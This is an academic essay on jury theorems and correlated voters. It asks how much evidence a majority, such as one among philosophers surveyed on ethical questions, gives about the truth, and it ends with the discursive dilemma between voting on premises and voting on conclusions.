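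*Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) gives an example in which each voter is right with probability 0.99 on half the questions and 0.49 on the other, difficult half. Across all the questions, a single voter is right with probability 0.74, while the probability that the majority is right approaches 0.50 as the group becomes very large. With 101 voters it is still about 0.71, so accuracy slightly below one half on the difficult questions does little harm to a committee's verdicts.

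The variation in p between questions also makes voters' scores correlated. Two voters are both right on a given question with probability p², so the covariance of their scores across the set equals the variance of p. In the mostly easy set that variance is 0.04, and dividing it by the variance of one voter's score, 0.7 × 0.3, gives a correlation ρ of 0.19. In the mostly misleading set, ρ is 0.25, which makes any number of voters equivalent to at most 4 independent ones. Yet even three independent voters with a competence of 0.6 would have a correct majority with probability 0.648, compared with 0.40 for the huge group. A small effective number of voters would explain why adding more doesn't help, but here adding more makes the majority less likely to be right.

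A huge majority is almost certainly right on the ventilator question if the question is one of the easy ones, and almost certainly wrong otherwise. For a hospital with only this question to settle, 0.80 would be our confidence that the question is easy, not a sign that the majority has a separate chance of error on each question. Polling another ten thousand people who share the same common causes would not change that confidence.

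### A group cannot beat its shared evidence

A jury can go wrong because the evidence fails to indicate the truth or because jurors misread the evidence. To separate these two sources of error, Dietrich and List imagine an ideal observer who doesn't know whether the defendant is guilty but interprets everything presented in court as well as possible. They assume that each juror has a probability above one half of agreeing with this observer, and that jurors misread the evidence independently of each other.

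Voting removes only the misreadings. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal observer, who is still wrong whenever the evidence is misleading. The probability of a correct verdict therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Write e for that probability, and M for the probability that a majority reads the evidence correctly. If jurors read all evidence equally well, the majority's verdict is correct with probability

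e × M + (1 − e) × (1 − M)

The second term covers cases in which the jury misreads misleading evidence and so reaches the truth by accident. Suppose e is 0.9 and each juror reads the evidence correctly with probability 0.6. One juror is right with probability 0.58, a majority of 25 jurors with probability 0.78 and a majority of 101 jurors with probability 0.88. However large the jury, this probability cannot exceed 0.90. Dietrich and List's model lowers the limit from certainty to e, whereas some earlier models, in which jurors follow opinion leaders or schools of thought, only slowed the approach to certainty.

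The ceiling also limits how confident a lopsided vote should make us. Suppose guilt and innocence seem equally likely before the vote, jurors have a competence of 0.6, and "guilty" wins by ten votes. On Condorcet's assumptions, each vote in the lead multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so ten votes make them about 58 to 1, a probability of 0.98. If the jurors share evidence that is misleading one time in ten, the same lead gives a probability of only 0.89, and even a unanimous vote of ten million jurors gives only 0.90. A court that convicts only when the probability of guilt exceeds 0.95 could therefore never convict on a vote alone, however many jurors it called.

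An ethics survey resembles this jury in that all respondents consider much the same facts and arguments. Adding respondents adds interpretations of that material, but not necessarily new facts or arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts this with doctors who each run a fresh test on the same patient, so each adds information. Even then, something in the patient's physiology might make all the tests unreliable.

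A large majority can be wrong about a moral question even if the available facts settle it. It is reasonable to think that many ethical questions are more like mathematical conjectures than criminal trials. A jury may lack the one fact that would settle the case, whereas a conjecture is true or false as a matter of logic. If ethics is like mathematics in this respect, an ideal thinker could reach the correct verdict on the ventilator from the facts already given, and e would be 1. But mathematicians can all find the same false conjecture plausible, and ordinary people can all share a misleading intuition. We can't then assume that each voter is more likely than not to agree with the ideal thinker.

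### Independence and competence are hard to have together

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the two main assumptions of Condorcet's theorem are almost never justified together. They imagine a government that asks its economic advisers, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming. Even if the advisers do not talk to one another, they all see the same reports of healthy banks and rely on the same theories. Across economic questions in general, good advisers are plausibly right more often than not. But across that range their errors are correlated, because some questions come with misleading data and others do not.

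We can restore independence by considering only questions on which the advisers share exactly these reports and theories. But these particular reports may be misleading, so we then have no reason to assume that the advisers are competent. Very few economists predicted the recession. Fixing more of the common causes strengthens the case for independence but weakens the case for competence.

The same dilemma affects the ventilator question. We may safely assume that people are usually right about medical ethics if we include questions such as whether a surgeon may operate drunk. That assumption is much less safe for the narrow question of whether a doctor may take a ventilator from one patient to save another, put in these words to people with this upbringing. Yet we can treat their verdicts as independent only for the narrow question.

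Dietrich and Spiekermann avoid the dilemma with a weaker assumption about competence. They still assume that votes are independent once the question and its common causes are fixed, but they let p fall below one half on some questions. They require high values of p to be at least as common as equally low ones. For example, a p of 0.7 must be at least as common as a p of 0.3, and the same must hold at every other distance from one half. The probability of a correct majority across all the questions then rises with the size of the group, but it approaches certainty only if no questions are misleading or evenly balanced. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this result the competence-sensitive jury theorem.

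We can see why it holds by returning to the two extra voters who can overturn a lead of one vote. On a question with competence p, going from 2m − 1 voters to 2m + 1 changes the majority's chance of being right by

C(2m − 1, m) × (p(1 − p))ᵐ × (2p − 1)

Replacing p by 1 − p reverses the sign of this expression but not its size. For example, going from one voter to three raises the majority's chance of being correct by 0.084 when p = 0.7 and lowers it by 0.084 when p = 0.3. If, for every p above one half, questions with that p are at least as common as questions with 1 − p, then the total gains are at least as large as the total losses each time the group grows.

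The condition is sufficient but not necessary for a group to do better than one voter. The mostly easy set violates it, because it contains questions with p = 0.3 and none with p = 0.7, yet 101 voters still do better on it than one voter does. The mostly misleading set also violates the condition, and a large group does worse on it than one voter.

Dietrich and Spiekermann find the condition plausible because competent people find more problems easy than difficult. That fairly describes economists over a career, but it is harder to accept for the moral questions that come to a vote. People disagree on most of these, and more than half of them may be misleading.

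The theorem also changes when educating voters is worthwhile. On Condorcet's assumptions, 100,000 voters with a competence of 0.51 are already practically infallible, so educating them would gain almost nothing. If p varies between questions, education matters a great deal, but only where it raises p from below one half to above it. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 on an easy question makes almost no difference to the majority verdict of a very large group, while raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 on a misleading question changes the verdict from almost certainly wrong to almost certainly right. Discussion among voters could help in the same way, even though it gives their votes more common causes.

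The argument so far assumes that each question has its own p. This assumption is more general than it looks, as the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s. His result applies if we have no way to tell the voters apart, so that any pattern of right and wrong votes is as likely for one selection of voters as for another of the same size, and if we could keep adding such voters without limit. The votes then behave exactly as if someone first drew p at random and the voters then erred independently. Krishna Ladha used this result in 1993 to show that a majority does at least as well as one voter for several families of distributions of p, and Dietrich and Spiekermann extended Ladha's theorem.

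De Finetti's result covers even some groups whose members copy each other. Suppose an urn holds two balls marked "right" and one marked "wrong". Each voter in turn draws a ball, votes accordingly, and returns it with another ball of the same kind, so early votes influence later ones. Every voter has a 2/3 chance of being right, and the correlation between any two votes, ρ, is 0.25. The majority of a very large group is right with probability of about 3/4, which is better than one voter but far from certain.

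### What competence and correlation guarantee

The limit for a huge majority depends on the whole distribution of p, which we will rarely know. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), Ladha (1992) used only the voters' average competence and how strongly their errors are correlated to state conditions under which a majority outperforms the average voter.

Ladha's lower bound follows from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. For any quantity with variance V, the probability of falling at least a distance d below its average is at most V/(V + d²). The vote share has an average of p, and the majority is wrong only if the share falls at least p − 1/2 below that average. The probability of a correct majority is therefore at least

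(p − 1/2)² / ((p − 1/2)² + V)

where V is the variance of the vote share, p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. If voters differ in competence, the argument still works with their average competence and whatever variance the vote share actually has.

This guarantee is higher than a single voter's p only when the effective number of voters exceeds (2p/(2p − 1))². That threshold is 36 for p = 0.6, just over 12 for p = 0.7, and about 5 for p = 0.9. Since the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, a group can meet this condition only if ρ is below about 0.08 when p = 0.7, or below about 0.03 when p = 0.6.

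These are strict requirements, and often they are stricter than necessary. For 25 independent voters with p = 0.6, the bound guarantees only 0.51, although the true figure is 0.85. But when voters share common causes, the guarantee can be all there is. Consider three sets of questions on which voters have the same average competence, 0.70, and practically the same error correlation, 0.19:

| Values of p in the set | Accuracy of a huge majority |
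|---|---|
| 0.967 on 36% of questions, 0.55 on 64% | 1.00 |
| 0.8 on 80% of questions, 0.3 on 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.9 on half the questions, just under 0.5 on the other half | 0.50 |

Ladha's bound for a huge group with these figures is 0.50, and the last set reaches it, so p and ρ alone cannot guarantee anything better. The economist Serguei Kaniovski worked out best and worst cases of this kind for a given competence and degree of correlation. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* reviews this literature and notes that groups with the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies. Even if we measured ρ perfectly, then, we would not know whether the majority in a large group of philosophers or AI models is right nearly always or only half the time.

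### When more voters first hurt and then help

Kaniovski also found that enlarging a positively correlated group can lower its accuracy up to a certain size and raise it beyond that. The first half of this result already appears with three voters. Suppose all pairs have correlation ρ and, as in Kaniovski's model, the three votes have no further dependence beyond what the pairs create. Two given voters are both right with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), and all three with probability p³ + 3ρp²(1 − p). The majority is right with three times the first probability minus twice the second, and the difference from a single voter simplifies to

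p(1 − p)(2p − 1)(1 − 3ρ)

When voters are better than chance, a majority vote of three is therefore less likely to be right than a single voter if ρ exceeds 1/3. For example, at p = 0.55 and ρ = 0.4, the probability of being right is 0.550 for one voter, 0.545 for three and 0.520 for five.

Common causes can also produce the later recovery. Suppose everyone is right on 20 percent of the questions, p is 0.55 on another 50 percent, and p is 0.25 on the remaining 30 percent. A single voter is then right with probability 0.55 overall. The majority's accuracy falls to 0.534 with three voters and 0.525 with seven, is almost back to 0.55 with 25, reaches 0.62 with 101, and approaches 0.70 as the group grows. Accuracy falls first because a few voters are enough to make the majority almost always wrong where p is 0.25, while the gains where p is 0.55 need a large group.

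A test on small groups can therefore mislead us about large ones. An ethics committee that compared panels of one, three and seven on these questions would conclude that voting reduces accuracy, although a panel of 101 would do better than any of them. On Dietrich and Spiekermann's 0.99 and 0.49 questions, all three panels would be right about 74 percent of the time. The committee would then conclude that size makes no difference, although a large enough panel would do much worse than one voter.

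### When correlation washes out

A large group can become almost certain to be right even when its members' votes are correlated. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that this happens if two main conditions hold. First, each voter must lean toward the truth, which for a yes-or-no question means being right with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin, whichever answer is correct. Second, the average covariance between pairs of voters must approach zero as the group grows. Pivato credits Ladha with a very similar result for yes-or-no votes and extends it to plurality votes, averages and many other aggregation rules.

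For a yes-or-no vote, the reason is that the variance of the vote share, V, has one part that comes from individual voters and shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and another that is roughly the average covariance between votes. If both parts approach zero, so does V, and Ladha's lower bound on the probability that the majority is correct approaches 1.

The average covariance can approach zero as the group grows, even if some voters strongly influence each other. Suppose each person's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with those of ten friends and none with anyone else's. The effective number of voters is then n/(1 + 10 × 0.3), so 1,000 people count as 250 and 10,000 count as 2,500. Pivato shows that the average covariance also approaches zero in any social network where the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population, even if a few people are extremely well connected, as is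 common in real networks. This no longer holds if everyone is linked to a fixed percentage of the population. If each person is linked to 1 percent of the others, with the same correlation of 0.3, the effective number never exceeds about 333.

Negative correlations also help, because they offset positive ones in the average. Pivato mentions a free press, adversarial trials and opposing parties as possible sources, but warns that the harm from correlation within each party may outweigh the benefit of opposition between parties.

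Unlike influence between friends, a cause that affects everyone correlates every pair of voters, so its contribution to the average does not shrink as more people join. To reduce it, we have to recruit voters whom it does not affect. Suppose we take 100 philosophers from a single school of thought, with a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between any two. They count as 3.3 independent voters. Ten philosophers from each of ten schools that have nothing in common would count as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 27. But real schools always have something in common, since their members are all human and usually live in the same century. If philosophers from different schools have even a correlation of 0.05, the 100 count as only 12, and adding more schools of the same kind can never bring the number above 20.

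## What a majority of philosophers is evidence of

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports on an online survey from late 2020 that was sent to 7,685 academic philosophers around the world. The 1,785 who completed it (23 percent) answered between 50 and 100 questions. They could accept a view, lean toward it, combine several views or write in their own. Their verdicts on some ethical questions are below, with "accept" and "lean toward" added together.

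| Question | Most common verdict | Rival verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| May a woman have an abortion in the first three months? | Yes, 82% | No, 13% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No, 75% | Yes, 18% |
| A trolley will kill five people. Should one turn it onto a track where it will kill one? | Turn it, 63% | Don't, 13% |
| Should one push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley and save the five? | Don't, 56% | Push, 22% |
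| Is moral realism true? | Yes, 62% | No, 26% |
| May we eat meat in ordinary circumstances? | Yes, 48% | No, but eggs and milk are fine, 27%; no animal products at all, 18% |

None of the main families of ethical theory has majority support among the philosophers surveyed. Virtue ethics, which starts from good character, was endorsed by 37 percent, deontology, which starts from duties, by 32 percent, and consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, by 31 percent. Some respondents endorsed more than one.

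These 1,785 verdicts have many causes in common. At least 835 of the respondents earned their doctorates in the United States, and 1,430 place themselves in the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking departments. Men answered more often than women. When Bourget and Chalmers corrected for gender and field, few results moved by more than three points, but such corrections can't add the views of traditions that the survey barely reached. They decline to offer the results as a guide to the truth, because they think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

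### Can numbers answer the skeptic?

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they know the same arguments and reason equally well. Suppose two peers reach opposite verdicts about the ventilator. At least one of them has made a mistake, and neither has any special reason to think it was the other. On the equal weight view, if one is 80 percent confident that the move is permissible and the other 20 percent, both should become 50 percent confident once they learn of the disagreement. David Christensen and others infer that philosophers should suspend judgment on many of the questions they argue about, since capable colleagues disagree with them on nearly all of these.

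Grundmann replies in *Doubts about philosophy?* that this follows only if the two sides are roughly equal in size. If 99 equally able philosophers agree and one dissents, the 99 need not suspend judgment. Thomas Kelly makes a similar point with a group of people looking at a distant sign whose first word is either "our" or "out". If a substantial majority reads "our", everyone has a reason to become more confident that it is. Both appeal to Condorcet. The reply does little to help philosophers in the minority. Bryan Frances argues that many philosophers hold their views irrationally, because they know that colleagues dispute these views, and sometimes that most specialists reject them, yet don't claim to be unusually good at finding the truth.

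Carey and Matheson, in *How Skeptical Is the Equal Weight View?*, had already accepted that numbers matter in principle. The logician Graham Priest believes that some contradictions are true, but his expertise need not unsettle everyone else, because so many other experts disagree with him. On the equal weight view, what we should believe depends on something like an election in which better-informed people have more votes, and such elections rarely end in a tie.

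Carey and Matheson argue that we seldom know which side the balance of opinion favors. A survey of living philosophers leaves out the dead, many of whom knew much the same arguments. Nobody knows how much more a metaphysician's vote on free will should count than a neuroscientist's or an undergraduate's. Two philosophers who took the same classes and had the same advisor provide less evidence together than two with no shared history, but we can't say how much less. They conclude that if we should suspend judgment about which side the balance of opinion favors, we should also suspend judgment about the question itself.

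Giving specialists' views more weight can reverse a result. Among survey respondents who took a side, 78 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. The specialists know the arguments best, but believers may be more likely to choose the field. To the extent that this explains the figure, the specialists' agreement is weaker evidence about the arguments. Bourget and Chalmers say their data don't show whether specializing affects belief or belief affects the choice of specialty.

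We don't know how far to discount a majority, but that doesn't make it worthless. To see how large the discount might be, we have to ask how much evidence a given count would provide under different assumptions about the voters.

### Before the vote and after it

Jury theorems give the probability, before anyone has voted, that the majority will be right. Once the votes are in, we want the probability that a view is true given that it won by this particular margin, and the two can be very different.

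Kelly imagines 50 independent voters who are each right with probability 0.6. Before they vote, the probability that most of them will be right is about 0.90, and the probability of a tie is about 0.04. Suppose the two answers seemed equally plausible beforehand and the voters split 30 to 20. The majority leads by ten votes, like the jury in the earlier example, so the odds that it is right are again 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of about 0.98. If they had split 26 to 24, the odds would have been only 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69.

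The figure of 0.98 depends on how confident we were in the winning answer before the vote. If our confidence based on the arguments had been only 0.10, the same split would raise it to about 0.87.

In this calculation, only the majority's lead in votes matters, so a split of 5,005 to 4,995 would favor the majority by the same 58 to 1. But 10,000 independent voters with a competence of 0.6 would give the correct answer about 6,000 votes, and would almost never divide so evenly. Anyone who saw that split should stop believing that the voters were independent with a competence of 0.6, instead of becoming 98 percent confident in the majority.

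Common causes make this problem unavoidable, because they give each question its own p. Suppose 80 percent of questions are clear, with p = 0.9, and 20 percent are misleading, with p = 0.4. A single voter is right 80 percent of the time, and so is the majority of a large group. Now suppose a large group splits 60 to 40. On a clear question, about 90 percent would have given the correct answer, so a split this narrow means the question is almost certainly misleading. On a misleading question, about 40 percent give the correct answer, which matches the minority's share. With 100 voters, the odds are about 3,300 to 1 that the minority is right, even though the majority is right on 80 percent of all questions.

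This conclusion depends entirely on the assumed types of question. If there were also questions with p = 0.6, and they were as common as those with p = 0.4, a 60–40 split would tell us nothing about which side was right. If they were three times as common, the majority would be right with probability 0.75. Goodin's point about 60–40 splits holds for any share s: in a very large group, competence on the question is either s or 1 − s. If the two answers seemed equally plausible beforehand,

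P(majority is right, given its share s) = f(s) / (f(s) + f(1 − s))

where f(s) measures how common questions with competence s are.

We can't learn whether f(s) exceeds f(1 − s) from a larger poll or a larger majority. Under Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition, high values of p are at least as common as equally low ones, so the majority is at least as likely to be right as the minority. Grundmann and Kelly need a slightly stronger condition. To count the 62 percent of philosophers who accept moral realism as evidence for it, they need questions on which 62 percent of philosophers are right to be more common than questions on which 62 percent are wrong.

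### Do philosophers begin with the right views?

Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, argues that we have no good reason to think that agreement among philosophers is a reliable sign of truth. Smith doubts philosophers' competence more than their independence. Smith thinks they read and influence one another but rarely adopt a view just because a leading figure holds it, and that journals reward them for saying something new.

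Psychologists have found that people gather and judge evidence in ways that favor what they already believe, which is called myside bias. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each group found the study that favored its own side more convincing. Later studies, mostly of university students, found that intelligence gave little or no protection against this bias. If philosophers reason this way, their competence on a question depends largely on whether they started with the right answer, and we can't check that without already knowing the answer.

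The problem extends even to abstract questions, about which few people arrive at university with convictions. Smith cites G. A. Cohen's recollection that most of his contemporaries at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic truths, which hold by virtue of meaning, and synthetic ones, while those who studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. The problem is worse in ethics, since people have views about killing and eating animals long before they study philosophy.

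But myside bias alone doesn't push competence below one half. Suppose half of philosophers keep the view they started with, while the other half reason impartially and are right with probability 0.7. If half of the starting views are correct, overall competence is 0.6, and it falls below one half only if fewer than 30 percent of them are correct. Smith concludes that agreement doesn't give us even a preliminary reason to accept a view. That would follow if good and bad starting points were equally common and nobody's reasoning improved on them, so that f(s) and f(1 − s) were equal. Myside bias makes these conditions harder to rule out, but doesn't show that they hold.

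### An estimate for scientific realism

A 2022 paper in *Synthese* calculates how dependent philosophers can be before their majority loses its value. It starts from the point that a skeptic who thinks disagreement is what makes philosophical beliefs unreasonable has to concede that some of them were reasonable before anyone learned of the disagreement. Following Grundmann, the paper treats a belief as reasonable only if it has a probability of at least 0.7, so a single philosopher must be right at least that often.

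The paper combines this with Dietrich and List's ideal observer of the shared evidence, and assumes the observer would be right with probability 0.85. For a philosopher to be right with probability 0.70, they must then agree with the ideal observer with probability 0.785, because 0.85 × 0.785 + 0.15 × 0.215 is about 0.70. The paper describes these values as somewhat arbitrary.

Its test case is scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories truly describe the world, including the parts we can't observe. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2009 survey, 75 percent of 931 philosophers favored realism, as did 60 percent of the 94 specialists in general philosophy of science. If shared evidence were the only source of dependence between philosophers' views, a majority in either group would have an almost exactly 0.85 probability of being right.

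Shared schools, teachers and fashions can correlate philosophers' errors, so the paper uses Ladha's lower bound on the reliability of a majority. If each philosopher has a competence of 0.785, the bound exceeds that competence only when the error correlation ρ is below about 0.13. Even at ρ = 0.1, the guaranteed gain is modest. The majority of the 931 then agrees with the ideal observer with probability at least 0.83, and so is right with probability at least 0.73, compared with 0.70 for one philosopher. Above 0.13, the majority may still do better than its members, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

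All these figures describe the group before it votes, and the actual votes fit them poorly. If 94 specialists made independent errors in reading the evidence, about 74 of them, give or take four, should have sided with the ideal observer. Only 56 favored realism, and even if the other 38 all opposed it, neither side comes near 74. The specialists must have more in common than their evidence, or be worse at reading it than the paper assumes.

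The paper suggests that we could estimate the correlation ρ by asking philosophers many questions and seeing how often each pair agrees. But we can't tell competence from shared error by agreement alone. Two philosophers would agree on about 66 percent of yes-or-no questions if their competence were 0.785 and ρ were 0, which comfortably meets the guarantee's conditions, but also if their competence were 0.6 and ρ were 0.30, which doesn't meet them.

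The 2020 survey gives some evidence against the idea that philosophers belong to a few uniform schools. Bourget and Chalmers found that the ten most informative answers together explained only about 12 percent of the variation in the rest. But an analysis of differences between respondents cannot detect an influence that pushes every philosopher toward the same answer.

### Changes since 2009

Bourget and Chalmers compared answers from similar sets of leading departments in 2009 and 2020. Support for moral realism rose from 56 to 60 percent. The share who would turn the trolley fell from 68 to 66 percent, while the share who would not rose from 8 to 12 percent.

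The larger side changed on one question in ethics. Internalists about moral motivation think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must have some motivation to do it, and externalists deny this. Internalists led 35 to 30 percent in 2009, and externalists led 33 to 30 percent in 2020, so someone who always sided with the larger group would have had to switch. This fits Carey and Matheson's further argument that even knowing which side is larger may not justify belief if philosophers could easily have divided differently.

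Philosophers who answered both surveys changed little as a group, with most shifts below two percentage points. We would expect this if myside bias were strong, but small net shifts can also hide many people changing their minds in opposite directions. The largest shift was on the trolley problem, where the share of these philosophers who would turn the trolley fell from 75 to 67 percent, although the case had not changed.

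Trolley verdicts also depend on the order of the questions. Among respondents who took a side, 89 percent would turn the trolley if they saw that case first, and 78 percent if they saw the footbridge case first. The difference was concentrated among those who would not push the man, of whom 84 percent would turn the trolley in the first order and 67 percent in the second. So at least one respondent in ten would have answered differently if the questions had been reversed, although their order has no bearing on what one should do. Such a strong effect was unusual in the survey, and a large majority favored turning the trolley in both orders. On a more evenly divided question, an effect of this size could change which side has the majority.

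### Grades instead of votes

Boyer-Kassem, in *Beyond Numbers*, rejects counting heads altogether when people can say how good they find each answer. Suppose three scientists grade two hypotheses.

| Scientist | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Fair | Good | B |
| Bob | Poor | Fair | B |
| Carmen | Excellent | Poor | A |

B wins by two votes to one. But A's grades are Excellent, Fair and Poor, while B's are Good, Fair and Poor. If we ignore who gave which grade, A's top grade is higher than B's and the other two are the same. Boyer-Kassem concludes that the number of people who believe something is not relevant evidence in such cases, and that we should instead use Majority Judgment, a rule that Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki devised for elections. It ranks answers by their median grade and breaks ties using the grades on either side of the median. Here both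 medians are Fair, and A wins the tie-break.

The example shows that votes discard information. Whether that information supports A depends on what the grades mean. If Carmen calls every idea she likes excellent, we learn little from her grade, and the two votes for B may be the better evidence. Boyer-Kassem assumes that everyone uses the grades in the same way, which is a strong assumption to make about philosophers. The rule also still relies on counting voters, since a median of Good means that at least half of them graded the answer Good or better.

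Majority Judgment picks the same winner as a majority vote when a question has two opposed answers and people who rate one higher rate the other lower, so it would probably leave the verdict on capital punishment unchanged. It could change which ethical theory wins. Virtue ethics has the most support, but a rival that fewer philosophers favor might have a better median grade if hardly anyone thought it was bad. The survey let respondents accept, reject or lean either way on each theory, so someone could check this for those who chose to rate all three. But if the same misleading intuition lowered most respondents' opinion of the correct theory, it would lower that theory's median grade too.

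## Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

Grades record how strongly people favor an answer, but not why. Most moral verdicts rest on several reasons, so we could ask people to vote on each reason and then work out the conclusion from the results. This can produce the opposite verdict from a direct vote on the conclusion, even if every voter is consistent.

Suppose three people discuss whether it is wrong to boil lobsters alive for a meal. They agree that it is wrong if and only if lobsters can suffer and causing such suffering for a meal is wrong.

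| Voter | Lobsters can suffer | Causing such suffering for a meal is wrong | Boiling lobsters alive is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three accept each reason, but only Ana accepts both, so the conclusion loses by two votes to one. Under the premise-based procedure, or premise vote, the group votes on each reason separately and derives the conclusion from the results, so it judges boiling lobsters alive to be wrong. Under the conclusion-based procedure, or conclusion vote, the group votes directly on the conclusion and judges the practice acceptable. A group that votes on all three columns contradicts itself, because it accepts both reasons but rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

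### From courtrooms to an impossibility theorem

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986 under the name "doctrinal paradox". In a typical case, three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract, which he did only if the contract forbade a certain act and he did it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2001 that any group that tries to base its decisions on reasons can face the same problem, and renamed it the "discursive dilemma".

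In *Collective Wisdom*, List retells a case from the political theorist Jon Elster. In 1789 the French Constituent Assembly debated whether the new parliament should have two chambers. Moderates wanted a stable regime and thought two chambers would stabilize it. Radicals also wanted stability but thought two chambers would undermine it. Reactionaries agreed with the moderates about the effect but wanted the regime to fail. The three groups were about equally large, so a majority wanted stability and a different majority thought two chambers would bring it. The Assembly voted only on the conclusion and rejected a second chamber. Elster thinks separate votes on the reasons might have led to a second chamber if everyone had voted honestly. As in the lobster case, one reason was about facts and the other about values.

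Such contradictions can be common. In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2002) calculates that if voters are equally likely to hold each of the four possible combinations of views on two premises, a group of three contradicts itself with probability 0.09 and a large group with probability 0.25. If each voter instead shares the views of Ana, Ben or Clara with probability 0.33 each, and rejects both premises with probability 0.01, a group of 101 contradicts itself with probability 0.999. A large group contradicts itself if more than half of its members accept each premise but fewer than half accept both.

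List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no aggregation rule, including majority vote, can meet five conditions at once when at least three people have to decide on logically connected propositions. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* explains the conditions and what a group could do if it gave one of them up.

| Condition | What it requires | What the group could do without it |
|---|---|---|
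| Pluralism | The rule works for every combination of consistent individual views | Vote on everything, but only when people's views are similar enough in structure |
| Systematic responsiveness | The group's verdict on a proposition depends only on people's verdicts on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition | Vote on the premises and derive the conclusion |
| Anonymity | Everyone's views count equally | Let one person decide everything |
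| Decisiveness | The group accepts either each proposition or its negation | Accept only what a large majority accepts, and leave the rest open |
| Integrity | The propositions that the group accepts can all be true together | Live with contradictions |

The lobster table is enough to prove the theorem for three voters. Two voters accept that lobsters can suffer, two accept that causing such suffering for a meal is wrong, and two accept that boiling lobsters alive is *not* wrong. If everyone counts equally and the rule treats all propositions alike, the group must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, decisiveness requires it to accept their negations: lobsters can't suffer, causing such suffering for a meal is not wrong, and boiling lobsters alive is wrong. That contradicts what everyone agreed about how the reasons bear on the conclusion.

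For larger odd-sized groups, we can add pairs of people, one who says yes to every column in the table and one who says no to them all. Support for the three propositions then remains equal. In an even-sized group, an equal split on one proposition is enough, because the proposition and its negation then have the same support. The theorem resembles an earlier one by the economist Kenneth Arrow about combining rankings, where majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

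A conclusion vote avoids the theorem by not asking the group about the reasons. Requiring large majorities also avoids it. If a group accepts a proposition only when more than two thirds of its members do, fewer than a third reject each proposition it accepts. At least one member therefore accepts all of any three such propositions, so the three can't contradict each other if that member is consistent. But this rule leaves many questions open. Under it, the philosophers in the 2020 survey would have a collective view on early abortion, which 82 percent found permissible, but not on moral realism, which 62 percent accepted.

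Asking for numbers instead of yes-or-no answers doesn't stop a group's conclusion from conflicting with its reasons. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert multiplies correctly, but the average output per worker times the average number of workers is 3,090 billion euros, while the average estimate of total output is 3,016 billion. Medians don't match either. People who estimated how many animals a practice harms, how badly it harms each one and how much harm it does in total would face the same problem.

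### Which vote is right more often?

A group can avoid contradicting itself with either procedure, so we can choose the one more likely to reach the truth. Suppose that each voter judges each premise correctly with probability 0.7, whether the premise is true or false, and that errors are independent across voters and premises.

If both premises are true and each voter accepts each one with probability 0.7, a voter accepts both, and therefore the conclusion, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. This is less than one half, so a large enough group almost certainly rejects the true conclusion, even though it would almost certainly accept each premise in a separate vote. The probability of rejecting the true conclusion rises slowly with group size because 0.49 is so close to one half. It is 0.58 with 101 voters, 0.74 with 1,001 and 0.98 with 10,001.

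If at least one premise is false, large groups get the conclusion right whether they vote on the premises or on the conclusion. A voter wrongly accepts the conclusion with probability 0.21 if one premise is false and 0.09 if both are. The table below assumes that all four combinations of true and false premises are equally likely. It also gives the probability that the group is right about both premises as well as the conclusion. When the group votes on the conclusion, it counts as right about all three if more than half of the voters judge both premises correctly.

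| Voters | Premise vote: right conclusion | Conclusion vote: right conclusion | Premise vote: right reasons too | Conclusion vote: right reasons too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.807 | 0.809 | 0.615 | 0.485 |
| 11 | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.850 | 0.473 |
| 101 | almost 1 | 0.855 | almost 1 | 0.420 |
| 1,001 | almost 1 | 0.816 | almost 1 | 0.263 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.750 | 1 | 0 |

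With three voters, the conclusion vote is very slightly more accurate than the premise vote. Bovens and Rabinowicz explain how this can happen in *Democracy and Argument*. Suppose that lobsters can't suffer when boiled, but that causing such suffering for a meal would be wrong. A voter who gets both premises wrong, thinking that lobsters do suffer but that it doesn't matter, still correctly concludes that boiling them is not wrong. Lucky mistakes like this help the conclusion vote more. When exactly one premise is false, three voters reach the right conclusion with probability 0.886 in a conclusion vote and 0.831 in a premise vote. When both premises are true, no mistake can be lucky, and the premise vote is more accurate, with a probability of 0.615 compared with 0.485.

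Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that the premise vote is always better at reaching the truth for the right reasons. Whenever a majority is right about both premises, a majority is also right about each one, but there can be a correct majority on each premise without a majority being right about both. If we care only about the conclusion, the premise vote is usually better, but the conclusion vote can be better when the group is small, its members are not very competent and the premises are unlikely to be true. For example, if each premise is true with probability 0.2, three voters reach the right conclusion with probability 0.928 in a conclusion vote and 0.901 in a premise vote.

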